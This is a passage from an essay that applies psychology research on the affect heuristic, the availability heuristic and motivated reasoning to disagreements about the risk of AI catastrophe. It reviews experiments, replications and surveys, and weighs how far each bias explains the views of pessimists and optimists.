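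A person's feeling about AI could change their estimates of both *p*, the chance of catastrophe, and *B*, the benefit of going ahead. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 40 units, waiting is worth nothing, and a person with no strong feelings puts *p* at 20% and *B* at 10. Going ahead then scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so this person is indifferent. Someone who likes AI might put *p* at 15% and *B* at 12, for a score of 4.2. Someone who dislikes it might put *p* at 25% and *B* at 8, for a score of −4. If their feelings had changed only *p*, the scores would have been 2.5 and −2.5. Changing both estimates pushes the two people further apart, and each will find that the risks and the benefits support the same conclusion.

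### Rating hazards against the clock

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on their feelings. They had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. An on-screen clock limited 28 of the students to 5.2 seconds per item, while the other 26 had no time limit.

For each item, the researchers correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The average correlation was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. The difference was biggest for alcoholic drinks, where the correlation was −0.71 among the hurried students and 0.07 among the others. But the groups were small, and a correlation of −0.37 among 28 people has a confidence interval from about −0.65 to 0.

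The result was weaker when the researchers looked at how each student's own ratings varied from item to item. The average correlation was then −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. This difference fell just short of significance, even on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and the others about 5.5, so neither group can have thought very hard.

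### Reading about only the risks or only the benefits

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 213 American students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology. Depending on the student's group, all three texts said that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high or that the benefit was low. The students then rated the risks and benefits again.

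One text described nuclear power's good safety record and said nothing about its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

Many students did not respond this way. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

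Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment in two preregistered studies, with 776 people in the United States and 776 in Britain. For each of the 12 texts, they compared the change in the rating the text was about with the change in the other rating. The correlation was −0.87 in the American study and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in 2000. These correlations look so large because they are based on group averages. They show that the pattern is consistent, but not that any one person's ratings are linked this closely.

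The replication also found an exception. The table shows the average change in the rating that the text did not mention.

| What participants read | Rating the text did not mention | Predicted change | Actual change, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

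People who read that a technology had little benefit believed it, but they did not see the technology as riskier. The original data may show the same exception, since two of the three texts about low benefits did not change risk ratings as predicted, and they were the only texts that failed to change the other rating. Efendic and colleagues suggest that reading about a small benefit may not evoke much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

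If people respond to AI in the same way, a warning about its dangers would also lower their hopes for it, and an advertisement promoting its benefits would also reduce their fears. But an article arguing that AI is overhyped would not make them more afraid.

### Was it a feeling?

Neither experiment measured how participants felt about the technologies after reading the texts. Efendic and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the affect heuristic but don't show that affect is the cause.

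They did ask the American participants about their general mood. Risk and benefit ratings were more strongly opposed among people in a better mood. An earlier experiment, however, had found this pattern stronger in people whom researchers had put in a bad mood. The two results may not conflict, because few of the Americans felt bad, but they don't clarify the role of feeling.

Participants might also have reached the second rating by reasoning. The text on the high risk of nuclear power says that the plants are complicated and can fail, and that someone will have to guard the waste for thousands of years. A reader who is then asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society may subtract those drawbacks from the benefits. Finucane and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that the text would cover only one side, but participants could still give a net judgment. Efendic and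 colleagues add that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Ordinary reasoning explains the exception in the table's last row at least as well as feeling does. People who learn that a power plant is prone to accidents have a reason to expect less from it, but learning that it produces little electricity gives them no reason to expect accidents.

### What Germans think of AI's risks and benefits

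Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them also in Germany, for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024, revised August 2025). Each person read 15 statements chosen at random from a list of 71, such as "AI promotes innovation" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

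People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the researchers, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The researchers also saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. PsyPost's *experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports that both groups exhibited the affect heuristic, but the correlations alone can't show that.

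A belief could produce the same correlation between perceived risk and benefit. Someone who thinks AI systems make a lot of mistakes will expect a self-driving car to be both more dangerous and less useful, whatever she feels about it. Age could explain only a little of the correlation. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same German public sample, reports that older people saw more risk (*r* = 0.20) and less benefit (*r* = −0.18). These links are weak, and holding age constant would reduce the correlation between risk and benefit only from −0.64 to −0.63.

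That paper also compares the statements with one another and finds that those that seemed riskier also seemed less useful (*r* = −0.52). This is even weaker evidence for the heuristic, because many of the statements are plainly good or bad news. The public thought "AI is misused by criminals" was the riskiest of all, and people can see that this is not a benefit without using a mental shortcut. AI making medical diagnoses would be a fairer test, since it could both save and harm patients.

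The published figures allow a rough check on whether one overall opinion shapes both the risk and benefit ratings. If it does, and the positive-or-negative rating measures that opinion well, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their separate correlations with that rating. Among the public, the product is −0.75 × 0.87, or −0.65, and the actual correlation is −0.64. Among the researchers, the product is −0.42 × 0.71, or −0.30, the same as the correlation Brauner and colleagues found. The match is poor across the 71 statements (−0.72 against −0.52), but the split over AI concerns differences between people.

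People's views of AI's risks and benefits seem to share a source. That source may be a feeling, but it could also be a considered opinion or a belief about how well AI works. But some people may have formed their overall opinion by thinking about the risks and benefits first.

Another result in the survey points away from the affect heuristic. Members of the public who thought the developments were more likely saw AI as both riskier (*r* = 0.21) and more useful (*r* = 0.14). These correlations are weak but plausible, since a more powerful technology can do more harm and more good. Many of the writers most worried about AI also expect great things from it if people can control it. Nielsen, for example, describes his fear of "recipes for ruin" in an essay about how to be an optimist. The affect heuristic fits these writers poorly. It fits Cowen better, since he expects large benefits and calls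 extinction a distant possibility, but the simpler explanation that he considered both questions and reached those conclusions would also fit.

### Famous names and easy examples

People judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this availability heuristic in 1973. In a 2021 study by Efendić, mentioned by Efendic and colleagues, getting people to recall examples changed their judgments of risk more than changing their feelings did.

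In one of their tasks, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

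Stuart McKelvie and others found this effect again in the 1990s, before preregistration was common. A better-known finding from the same paper has held up less well. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether letters such as K are more common as the first or the third letter of a word. Most people said the first, supposedly because words are easier to think of by their first letter, but all five letters in the task are more common in third place. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters and found that people's estimates followed the true frequencies fairly well, without the error that availability predicts.

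In the names task, people might have gone by how many names they could remember or by how easily the names came to them. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated these in 1991 by asking people for either six examples of times they had been assertive, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. Those who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six (5.2 against 6.3 out of 10), the opposite of what would be expected if they had gone by the number of examples. Among people asked for times they had been unassertive, those who listed twelve rated themselves as more assertive than those who listed six (6.2 against 5.2).

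Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies of this kind in 2018 and found a medium-sized average effect. Correcting for possible publication bias reduced it by up to a third, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the published studies suggest. How easy people found the task accounted for only about a third to a half of the effect.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

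People's predictions about AI depend less on remembering examples than on imagining what might happen. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team.

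In 1991, Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments in which people imagined or explained an outcome, and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true can make them more confident in it. Availability is only part of his explanation. While people assume that Carter has won, they think about the whole question in terms of his winning and interpret the evidence to fit, and they don't fully undo this when they later judge the odds. Considering a different outcome reduces the effect.

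Koehler's review describes many experiments with similar results, but he did not pool them into one estimate or correct for unpublished failures. The finding is therefore less well established than the ease-of-recall effect, even though more of the argument about AI depends on the finding.

Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and others asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made them think it less likely.

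### Does talking about doom make people gloomier?

Cowen wrote in his Marginal Revolution post that long discussion leads to pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than creation. He was accusing people concerned about AI risk of relying on something like the availability heuristic.

Carroll's and Koehler's work supports part of Cowen's argument. Someone who spends an evening working out how AI could kill everyone will probably come to think it more likely, even if she has learned nothing new. But an evening spent imagining cheap medicine and abundant energy should make those seem more likely too. Cowen's argument also depends on disasters being easier to imagine than good outcomes, and none of these experiments compared the two for AI. Brauner and colleagues describe a British study of eight common stories about AI, four of them hopeful, so people do have good outcomes to imagine.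 However, participants found only two of the eight more attractive than worrying.

A long discussion may also affect people differently than Cowen expects. Schwarz and colleagues found that people became less convinced when they had to produce more examples than came easily. If the same holds for AI, asking someone for three ways it could end in disaster might frighten her, but asking for twelve might reassure her. A long discussion would then make people more pessimistic only if the scenarios kept coming easily, perhaps because other people supplied them.

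Cowen also says that people become pessimistic because "it is easier to destroy than create". If that is true of the world, and not only of stories about it, it is a reason to worry. A complicated society can fail in many ways, and a person who notices this while thinking about AI may be correcting earlier complacency. The experiments on imagination show that people judge an outcome more likely when they picture it, but they can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

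Cowen recommends that people pull away from the discussion. Koehler's review suggests that they could instead describe a good future, or a future in which a pause goes badly, in as much detail as the catastrophe.

His own examples may be open to the same criticism. He reassures his readers with the printing press, fossil fuels and fire, which are among the first technologies anyone would think of. Tversky and Kahneman's listeners overestimated the size of the group with the famous names, and a reader who judges technology by its most famous successes could make a similar mistake. Some famous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are less reassuring. But none has ended civilisation, and if one had ended humanity, no one would be around to remember it.

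### A disaster no one can remember

That last point is also the basis of the opposite accusation, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Cowen names as an example of an extreme pessimist, made in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks. On this view, a catastrophe that has never happened feels impossible because people have no memory of one. He cited flood research that found many people would not buy insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, apparently because they could not picture a flood worse than the ones they remembered. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing the small floods that would have kept people careful.

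Experiments on learning from experience give this some support. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had some people read the odds of a gamble and others learn them by trying it repeatedly. Those who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who learned from experience tended to choose as if they were less likely. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed that the two groups choose differently, though the size of the difference varied with the type of gamble.

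This is partly because people who try a gamble only a few times often never see the rare outcome. If something happens 1% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing it. Experience of AI is even less informative about extinction, because everyone who has that experience has seen no extinctions, whatever the odds were.

The invented-disease experiment also supports Yudkowsky. If Nielsen is right that no one should expect to foresee how a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, then the catastrophe is hard to imagine, like the disease's obscure symptoms, and people who try and fail to picture it may think it less likely for that reason. A skeptic who demands a detailed scenario, gets a vague one, and feels reassured may be showing the same effect. But she may also be reasoning well, since sometimes no one can describe a danger because there isn't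 one.

The accusation does not fit the general public, though. The Germans whom Brauner and colleagues surveyed thought "AI will destroy humanity" was more likely than the researchers did. People have no memories of an AI catastrophe, but they have seen films about one and read warnings from scientists. Brauner and colleagues cite an argument from 2019 that public awareness of existential risk from AI comes more from what experts say than from anything that has happened.

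Both accusations could therefore be right about different people. Someone who knows AI mainly from years of using software that sometimes fails but never kills anyone resembles the people who learned a gamble's odds by trying it, and may underestimate the risk of a rare disaster. A person who knows AI mainly from written scenarios is more like those who read the odds, and may overestimate that risk. The two could agree that nobody knows what AI will do and still feel very differently about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility.

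### Headlines and killer robots

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of headlines about AI catastrophe in three preregistered experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about the immediate harms.

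This is the closest anyone has come to testing Cowen's accusation on AI, and it confirms that stories of disaster can raise concern. But a person who reads a headline saying that scientists fear extinction also learns something about what scientists think, and it is reasonable to become more concerned as a result. To isolate the effect of availability, the researchers would have needed headlines that made disaster easier to picture without giving any further reason to expect it.

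The evidence on fiction is weaker. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. People choose which films to watch, so this doesn't show that the films changed anyone's mind. Part of the link also depended on people being reminded of such films before they gave their opinions. That looks like availability, though the study measured support for a weapons policy, not estimates of risk.

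### Affect and availability on the three tests

The effect that Finucane and colleagues found in their second experiment replicates well, except when people read that a benefit is low. The time-pressure result has much weaker support, and neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause. If they are, the affect heuristic can lead people to opposite conclusions about AI, because some like it and others don't. It would explain why someone who thinks AI's benefits are high tends to think its risks are low, and vice versa, but not why people's feelings about AI differ. Those feelings may differ because people know or believe different things.

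Surveys have found the predicted correlation in judgments about AI, but no one seems to have run the experiment. Researchers could easily give people a text about AI's medical benefits with no mention of its dangers, measure how they feel about AI, and ask them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the text lowered that estimate, and did so mainly in people whose feelings had improved, the affect heuristic would have much better support.

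Availability has a mixed record on the first test. The famous-names effect and the ease-of-recall effect have held up, the letter task has not, and the effect of imagining an outcome needs a modern replication. Availability can lead people to opposite conclusions if different things come to mind, such as failed software for one person and films for another. Hoes and Gilardi provide some evidence that it affects judgments about AI, though they can't separate the effect of a headline's vividness from the effect of its content.

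A better experiment would have people write their own scenarios, so that they learn nothing from the researchers. Some would describe AI catastrophes and others futures in which AI goes well, and each person would write either two scenarios or ten. If Cowen is right, writing about catastrophe should raise estimates of the danger more than writing about success lowers them, and ten scenarios should have a larger effect than two. If how easily scenarios come to mind matters more than how many people write, as Schwarz and colleagues found, the people who struggle to think of ten catastrophes should end up less worried than those asked for only two.

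## Motivated reasoning: reading uncertainty the way one prefers

Suppose an engineer with shares in an AI company and a campaigner who has spent ten years warning about AI both read that nobody can predict what the technology will do. The engineer decides that the warnings are speculative, while the campaigner decides that the company is gambling. Each has found support for what they were already doing. If they reached those conclusions because they wanted to, this is motivated reasoning.

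The affect heuristic and availability can also change what people believe about AI, but motivated reasoning shifts beliefs toward what people want to be true. An admission that nobody knows the answer leaves people a lot of freedom to believe what they prefer, because there is little evidence to contradict them.

### How far a wish can move a belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and don't notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. If they can't build a good enough case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

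In one of the experiments Kunda reviews, she and Sanitioso led some students to think that extraverts do better academically, and others that introverts do. The students then saw themselves as having more of whichever trait they thought led to success. But most of them were already extraverts, and those who had heard that introversion was better still described themselves as extraverts, though less strongly. What they knew about themselves limited how far their wish to have the better trait could change their opinion.

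Motivated reasoning can move an opinion further when the question is vague. David Dunning and colleagues found that people were more inclined to think themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, than on clear-cut ones. The tendency weakened when people had to use a specific definition. Much of the argument about AI uses similarly vague words. A company can call a system "safe" because it refuses to explain how to make a bomb, while a critic calls the same system "unsafe" because nobody understands how it works inside.

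Wanting to be right can counteract a wish for a particular answer. Philip Tetlock found that people showed less of some biases when they expected to have to justify their judgments, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Those who learned it afterwards had presumably already interpreted what they read. However, Kunda points out that incentives to be accurate fail when people don't know a better way of thinking about the problem. That may often be true of AI, since forecasters have no proven method for predicting extinction.

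Kunda also describes a 1960 experiment by William McGuire that bears on Cowen's claim that disruption is coming anyway. When McGuire persuaded people that certain events were more likely, they came to see those events as more desirable, perhaps because they wanted to look forward to a pleasant future. Someone who decides that nobody can stop AI might warm to it for the same reason, in which case the belief about what will happen produces the wish.

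### Filling in a range

Experts who are unsure of a number often give a range without saying which values in it are more likely. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, studied how people judge those likelihoods for themselves. In one of the study's forecasts, as described by Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, a law letting citizens carry concealed guns would reduce the number of sexual assaults by between 500 and 9,000. Participants chose the pattern of likelihood they thought fitted the range: evenly spread, highest in the middle, or tilted towards one end.

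People who supported gun rights mostly chose the pattern with a peak in the middle or the one tilted towards 9,000, while people less keen on guns typically chose the one tilted towards 500. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports a similar result for a forecast of global warming. People who accepted climate change tended to see a peak in the middle or a tilt towards higher temperatures, and those who did not tended to see an even spread or a tilt towards lower temperatures.

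Only some of these differences would change a person's best guess. An even spread and a central peak have the same average, 4,750 fewer assaults in the gun example, but a tilt changes the average. If the likelihood rises steadily from zero at 500 to a maximum at 9,000, the average is about 6,170, and if it falls steadily instead, the average is about 3,330. Two people could therefore accept the same forecast, yet one could expect almost twice as large an effect as the other.

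The same thing could happen with the chance of an AI catastrophe. In one row of the table on ambiguity aversion, building AI carried a chance of between 1% and 20%, and pausing carried a known 12%. Someone who leans towards the top of the range in this way would put the chance from building at about 13.7% and choose to pause. Someone who leans towards the bottom would put it at about 7.3% and choose to build. The two agree on the range, are equally tolerant of ambiguity, and could both honestly say that nobody knows the exact figure.

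In two studies, Dieckmann and colleagues found that the effect remained after they allowed for participants' skill with numbers and general reasoning ability. The effect weakened when the researchers made the right interpretation clear. In one instance, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a graph of the distribution eliminated it. Earlier work by the same team suggests a simpler remedy, since fewer people misread a range when it came with a best estimate and a level of confidence. A forecaster who says "between 1% and 20%, most likely about 4%" leaves less open to interpretation. But other forecasters will give different best estimates about AI, and readers can choose among them.

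This laboratory result comes closest to the split over AI, because participants received identical uncertainty and read it in opposite ways. It is less clear that their wishes caused the difference. A supporter of gun rights may have read arguments that armed citizens deter a lot of crime, and if a range doesn't show which values are more likely, she can use what she already believes to judge that. The graph would then have worked because it gave her the missing information, not because it stopped her from reading the range the way she preferred.

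### Opposing editorials on climate change

Corner, Whitmarsh and Xenias (2012), in *Uncertainty, scepticism and attitudes towards climate change*, created uncertainty by giving people two invented newspaper editorials that contradicted each other. The 173 participants were psychology students at Cardiff University, 155 of them women. They answered 17 questions about climate change, read and rated the editorials, and then answered the questions again.

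For 88 of the students, the editorials disagreed about the science. One editorial argued that people who can't predict the weather can't predict the climate either, which is close to an argument from ignorance. For the other 85, the editorials disagreed about politics and morality. One accused American politicians of treason against the planet, and the other accused environmentalists of exaggeration.

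Corner and colleagues divided the students at the midpoint of their first answers. The table shows the average ratings, on scales from −2 to +2.

| | Less skeptical students | More skeptical students |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial stressing climate change: how convincing | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Editorial doubting it: how convincing | −0.36 | 0.46 |
| Editorial stressing climate change: how reliable | 0.41 | −0.04 |
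| Editorial doubting it: how reliable | −0.39 | 0.09 |

Each group preferred the editorial that agreed with it, except that the more skeptical students found the two editorials on science about equally reliable. Corner and colleagues suggest that existing attitudes may affect how people read political opinion more than how they read facts and figures.

Both groups became slightly more skeptical, and they did not move further apart. The average for the whole sample went from −0.24 to −0.16 on a scale from −2 to +2, about an eighth of a standard deviation. When asked directly, though, the less skeptical students said that the editorials had made them a little more convinced about climate change, which is the opposite of how their answers had changed.

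If people respond to AI in the same way, an article that presents both a worried expert and an unworried one would not move the two sides further apart, although readers might think it had. It could even make everyone slightly more doubtful that there is a problem. Motivated reasoning would then help sustain an existing disagreement, because neither side finds the other's expert convincing, but something else would have had to start it.

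The experiment has weaknesses as a test of committed people. The "more skeptical" students averaged only 0.29 on the scale, so many of them were close to undecided. Corner and colleagues also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading the editorials, so they could not tell whether repeating the questions caused part of the shift.

In a 2010 study by Thomas Morton and others, the effect of uncertainty depended on how the researchers described it. When people read that losses might not happen if society took precautions, uncertainty strengthened their intention to act. The same uncertainty about AI could likewise seem like a reason to take precautions ("we might still avoid this") or to ignore the warnings ("this might never happen").

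### Evidence on the death penalty

The Cardiff study followed the method of an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same evidence for and against it. People on each side accepted the evidence they agreed with and found fault with the rest. Afterwards, both sides said they were surer of their views.

Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed the first part of this, that people judge evidence more favourably when they agree with it. There is less support for the second part, that balanced evidence makes opponents more extreme. Corner and colleagues note that people seem to grow further apart mostly when researchers ask them whether their views have changed, as in 1979, and much less reliably when researchers measure their views before and after. These better before-and-after measurements give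 little reason to expect that publishing more research on AI risk would deepen the split, as it could if balanced evidence made opponents more extreme.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) cites several studies in which people did change their minds in response to evidence, and one suggesting that voters who keep hearing bad things about a candidate they like eventually turn against him. For AI catastrophe, though, the decisive evidence might arrive too late to be useful. A decade without catastrophe would not settle the matter, because worried people could say that the dangerous systems were still to come.

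Liberals and conservatives appear about equally prone to motivated reasoning. In 2019, Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants, in which people judged otherwise similar information that either suited or didn't suit their politics. The average bias was *r* = 0.245 (roughly *d* = 0.5), and it was almost the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). If this symmetry extends to AI, neither camp can explain the disagreement by saying that only the other one reasons this way. But the experiments compared political groups, and people on the two sides of the AI debate may differ in other respects.

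### Are clever people worse?

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 people a table of numbers that was easy to misread. The neutral version showed how many people's rashes had got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. The political version showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

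Such tables can mislead because the larger number can belong to the worse result. Another team used a table with 25 and 7 in one row and 32 and 18 in the other. If these are the numbers of people who got better and worse, the second row has more recoveries but a lower recovery rate, 64% against 78%, and a reader has to work out the proportions to see this.

In a study by Kahan and colleagues, conservatives did better when the right answer was that gun control had increased crime, and liberals did better when it was that gun control had reduced crime. Surprisingly, this gap was widest among people who were good with numbers. The researchers concluded that such people use their ability selectively, doing the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious answer.

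The finding that numerical skill strengthens motivated reasoning has mostly failed to replicate. If it were right, the most technically skilled people in the AI debate would also be the best at defending whatever they wanted to believe, which would help explain why experts disagree. Persson, Andersson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), did not find the effect in a large sample. Neither did two other teams cited by Gustafsson and colleagues, who also mention a fourth team whose results support it. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large 2023 study of a sample chosen to represent the American public.

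In an earlier study that failed to replicate the effect, Ballarini and Sloman found that people's politics influenced their answers but that skill with numbers did not strengthen that influence. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation even if it contradicted their beliefs. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog (2017) then discussed whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a convincing replication. The question was fair then, but it matters less now that results from the larger studies are available.

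The basic gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers is much more robust. For example, in a 2022 experiment by Lind and others with about 1,000 participants, 69% answered correctly when the right answer suited their views and 51% when it didn't.

Gustafsson and colleagues tried to close this gap. They gave 974 British residents either the skin cream problem or one about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. Participants again did better when the right answer fitted their ideology. A written explanation of how to do the calculation helped only slightly. In a second experiment, the bias shrank substantially when the researchers put the percentages in the table. They preregistered the first experiment but departed from parts of the plan, including how they divided participants by ideology.

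So people seem willing to accept an unwelcome answer once they can see it, which supports Kunda's view that there are limits to how much wishes influence beliefs. Many of them may have found the sums too much trouble and relied on what they already thought. Nobody can supply percentages that show what a superintelligence would do, and following a long technical argument about it takes far more effort than dividing 25 by 32. Existing views should therefore have an unusually strong influence on what people conclude about AI, whether or not wishes play a part.

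### An unbiased person can give the same answers

If you saw snow falling and your thermometer read 30°C, you would conclude that it was broken, but you would believe a reading of −2°C without question. You would be applying a stricter standard to the reading that contradicts your belief, as Lord, Ross and Lepper's participants did, but your wishes about the weather would not influence your judgment.

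Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experimental designs often have an identification problem, meaning they can't show that a motive caused the result. People who start with different beliefs, or who trust different sources, can reason without any bias and still rate the same evidence differently. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s had already raised this objection to all the research that was supposed to show motivated reasoning.

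Suppose an AI company announces that its new model passed every safety test. One reader has worked with the testers, knows they are thorough, and is reassured. Another remembers that the company kept quiet about an earlier accident and is not reassured. An experimenter who knew only that the first reader liked AI and the second disliked it might record both responses as motivated reasoning.

This problem is severe in political experiments because people's beliefs and wishes usually coincide. Supporters of gun control, for example, tend both to believe that it works and to want it to work. The problem should be less severe for AI, because most people who expect a catastrophe would presumably be delighted to be wrong. If wishes about the outcome were the main influence, they would make everyone more optimistic, and the people worried about the risks would be those who had resisted that influence.

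Motivated reasoning can therefore explain the pessimists only if they want something else, such as to be proved right, to keep their friends' respect, or to go on doing work that matters. Such motives are plausible, and Hutmacher and colleagues think that people reason this way most when a belief is central to their sense of who they are. But these motives would have to outweigh a strong wish not to die.

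### How to tell a wish from a belief

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan proposes a design for distinguishing politically motivated reasoning from an honest search for the truth. The researcher gives people the same piece of evidence, varies whether it suits their political group, and checks whether they give it a different weight. This is better than comparing reactions to different pieces of evidence, but it doesn't fully separate the two kinds of reasoning, because evidence that suits a person's group will usually fit their beliefs too.

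Jared Celniker and Ditto took a more direct approach in a 2024 experiment, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe. They asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy. Only some were told what the study had found, so the others' judgments provided a baseline unaffected by beliefs or wishes about the result. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to biased judgments.

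This is probably the best evidence described here that wanting something to be true has an effect of its own. But as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, people may believe a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe it works, and asking two questions doesn't fully separate these possibilities.

A researcher could avoid that difficulty by randomly assigning what each person wants. With enough people, the two groups will start with similar beliefs and similar trust in the experts, so any later difference must come from what the researcher did. Kunda and Sanitioso's experiment on extraverts works like this, but it gave the students information along with the motive. Students at a good university know that they have succeeded academically, so if they learn that extraverts tend to succeed, they can reasonably infer that they are probably a bit more extraverted than they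 thought.

Financial stakes would allow a cleaner test of motivated reasoning, because owning a share in something gives a person no evidence about how dangerous it is. A researcher could randomly give half the participants a small stake in a fund that pays out if AI development speeds up, and the other half a stake in one that pays out if governments slow it down.

### Who has a reason to want what

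Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of having something to gain. The charge against people who build AI is mainly about money. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Staff who hold shares in their employer have a similar interest, and if development slowed, they could also lose promotions and the standing that comes with working on the most advanced systems.

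Enjoyment of the work may matter as much. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, describes a conversation between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton was not hopeful about how governments would use the technology. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

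In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same accusation against people who warn about AI. He argued that professional experts on AI risk are paid to be pessimistic and that their movement had become a cult. He also suggested that some people who build AI warn about it to make their own work seem important. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so he has a large financial interest in the opposite conclusion, though that doesn't make him wrong.

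None of this is evidence that a motive has changed anyone's judgment, because a motive can affect what people do without affecting what they believe. By Hinton's own account, the pleasure of discovery kept him working but had not persuaded him that the results would be good. An AI company's incentive to avoid oversight could similarly influence what it tells legislators without changing what its engineers privately believe.

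People also choose their jobs partly because of what they think about AI. Someone who considers it safe and useful is more likely to join a company that builds it, while someone who considers it dangerous is more likely to join a charity that warns about it. A survey could therefore find that opinions correlate perfectly with who pays people's salaries, even if no salary had ever changed anyone's opinion. Following the same people over time would be more informative, because it could show whether their estimates of the danger fall after they receive shares in an AI company or rise after they win a grant to study it. Even then, what they learned in the new job might justify the change.

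In one experiment that Kunda reviews, Steven Neuberg and Susan Fiske told some people that their reward would depend on how well a partner performed, and told others that it would depend only on themselves. Those who depended on the partner paid more attention to the partner's self-description and liked the partner more, as long as nothing in it clashed with their expectations. An employee with shares depends on the company in a similar way, and perhaps also studies it more closely and thinks better of it. That would make such employees both better informed and more biased than outsiders, so it would be a mistake either to defer to them or to ignore them.

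A person's motives can also conflict. An engineer with valuable shares may care about his children's future. A safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being real also wants to survive. The worried people who advised Yglesias to buy Nvidia shares stood to profit from the boom that frightened them, if they took their own advice. Anyone who wants to predict opinions from interests has to decide which interest counts, and may be tempted to choose it after seeing the opinion.

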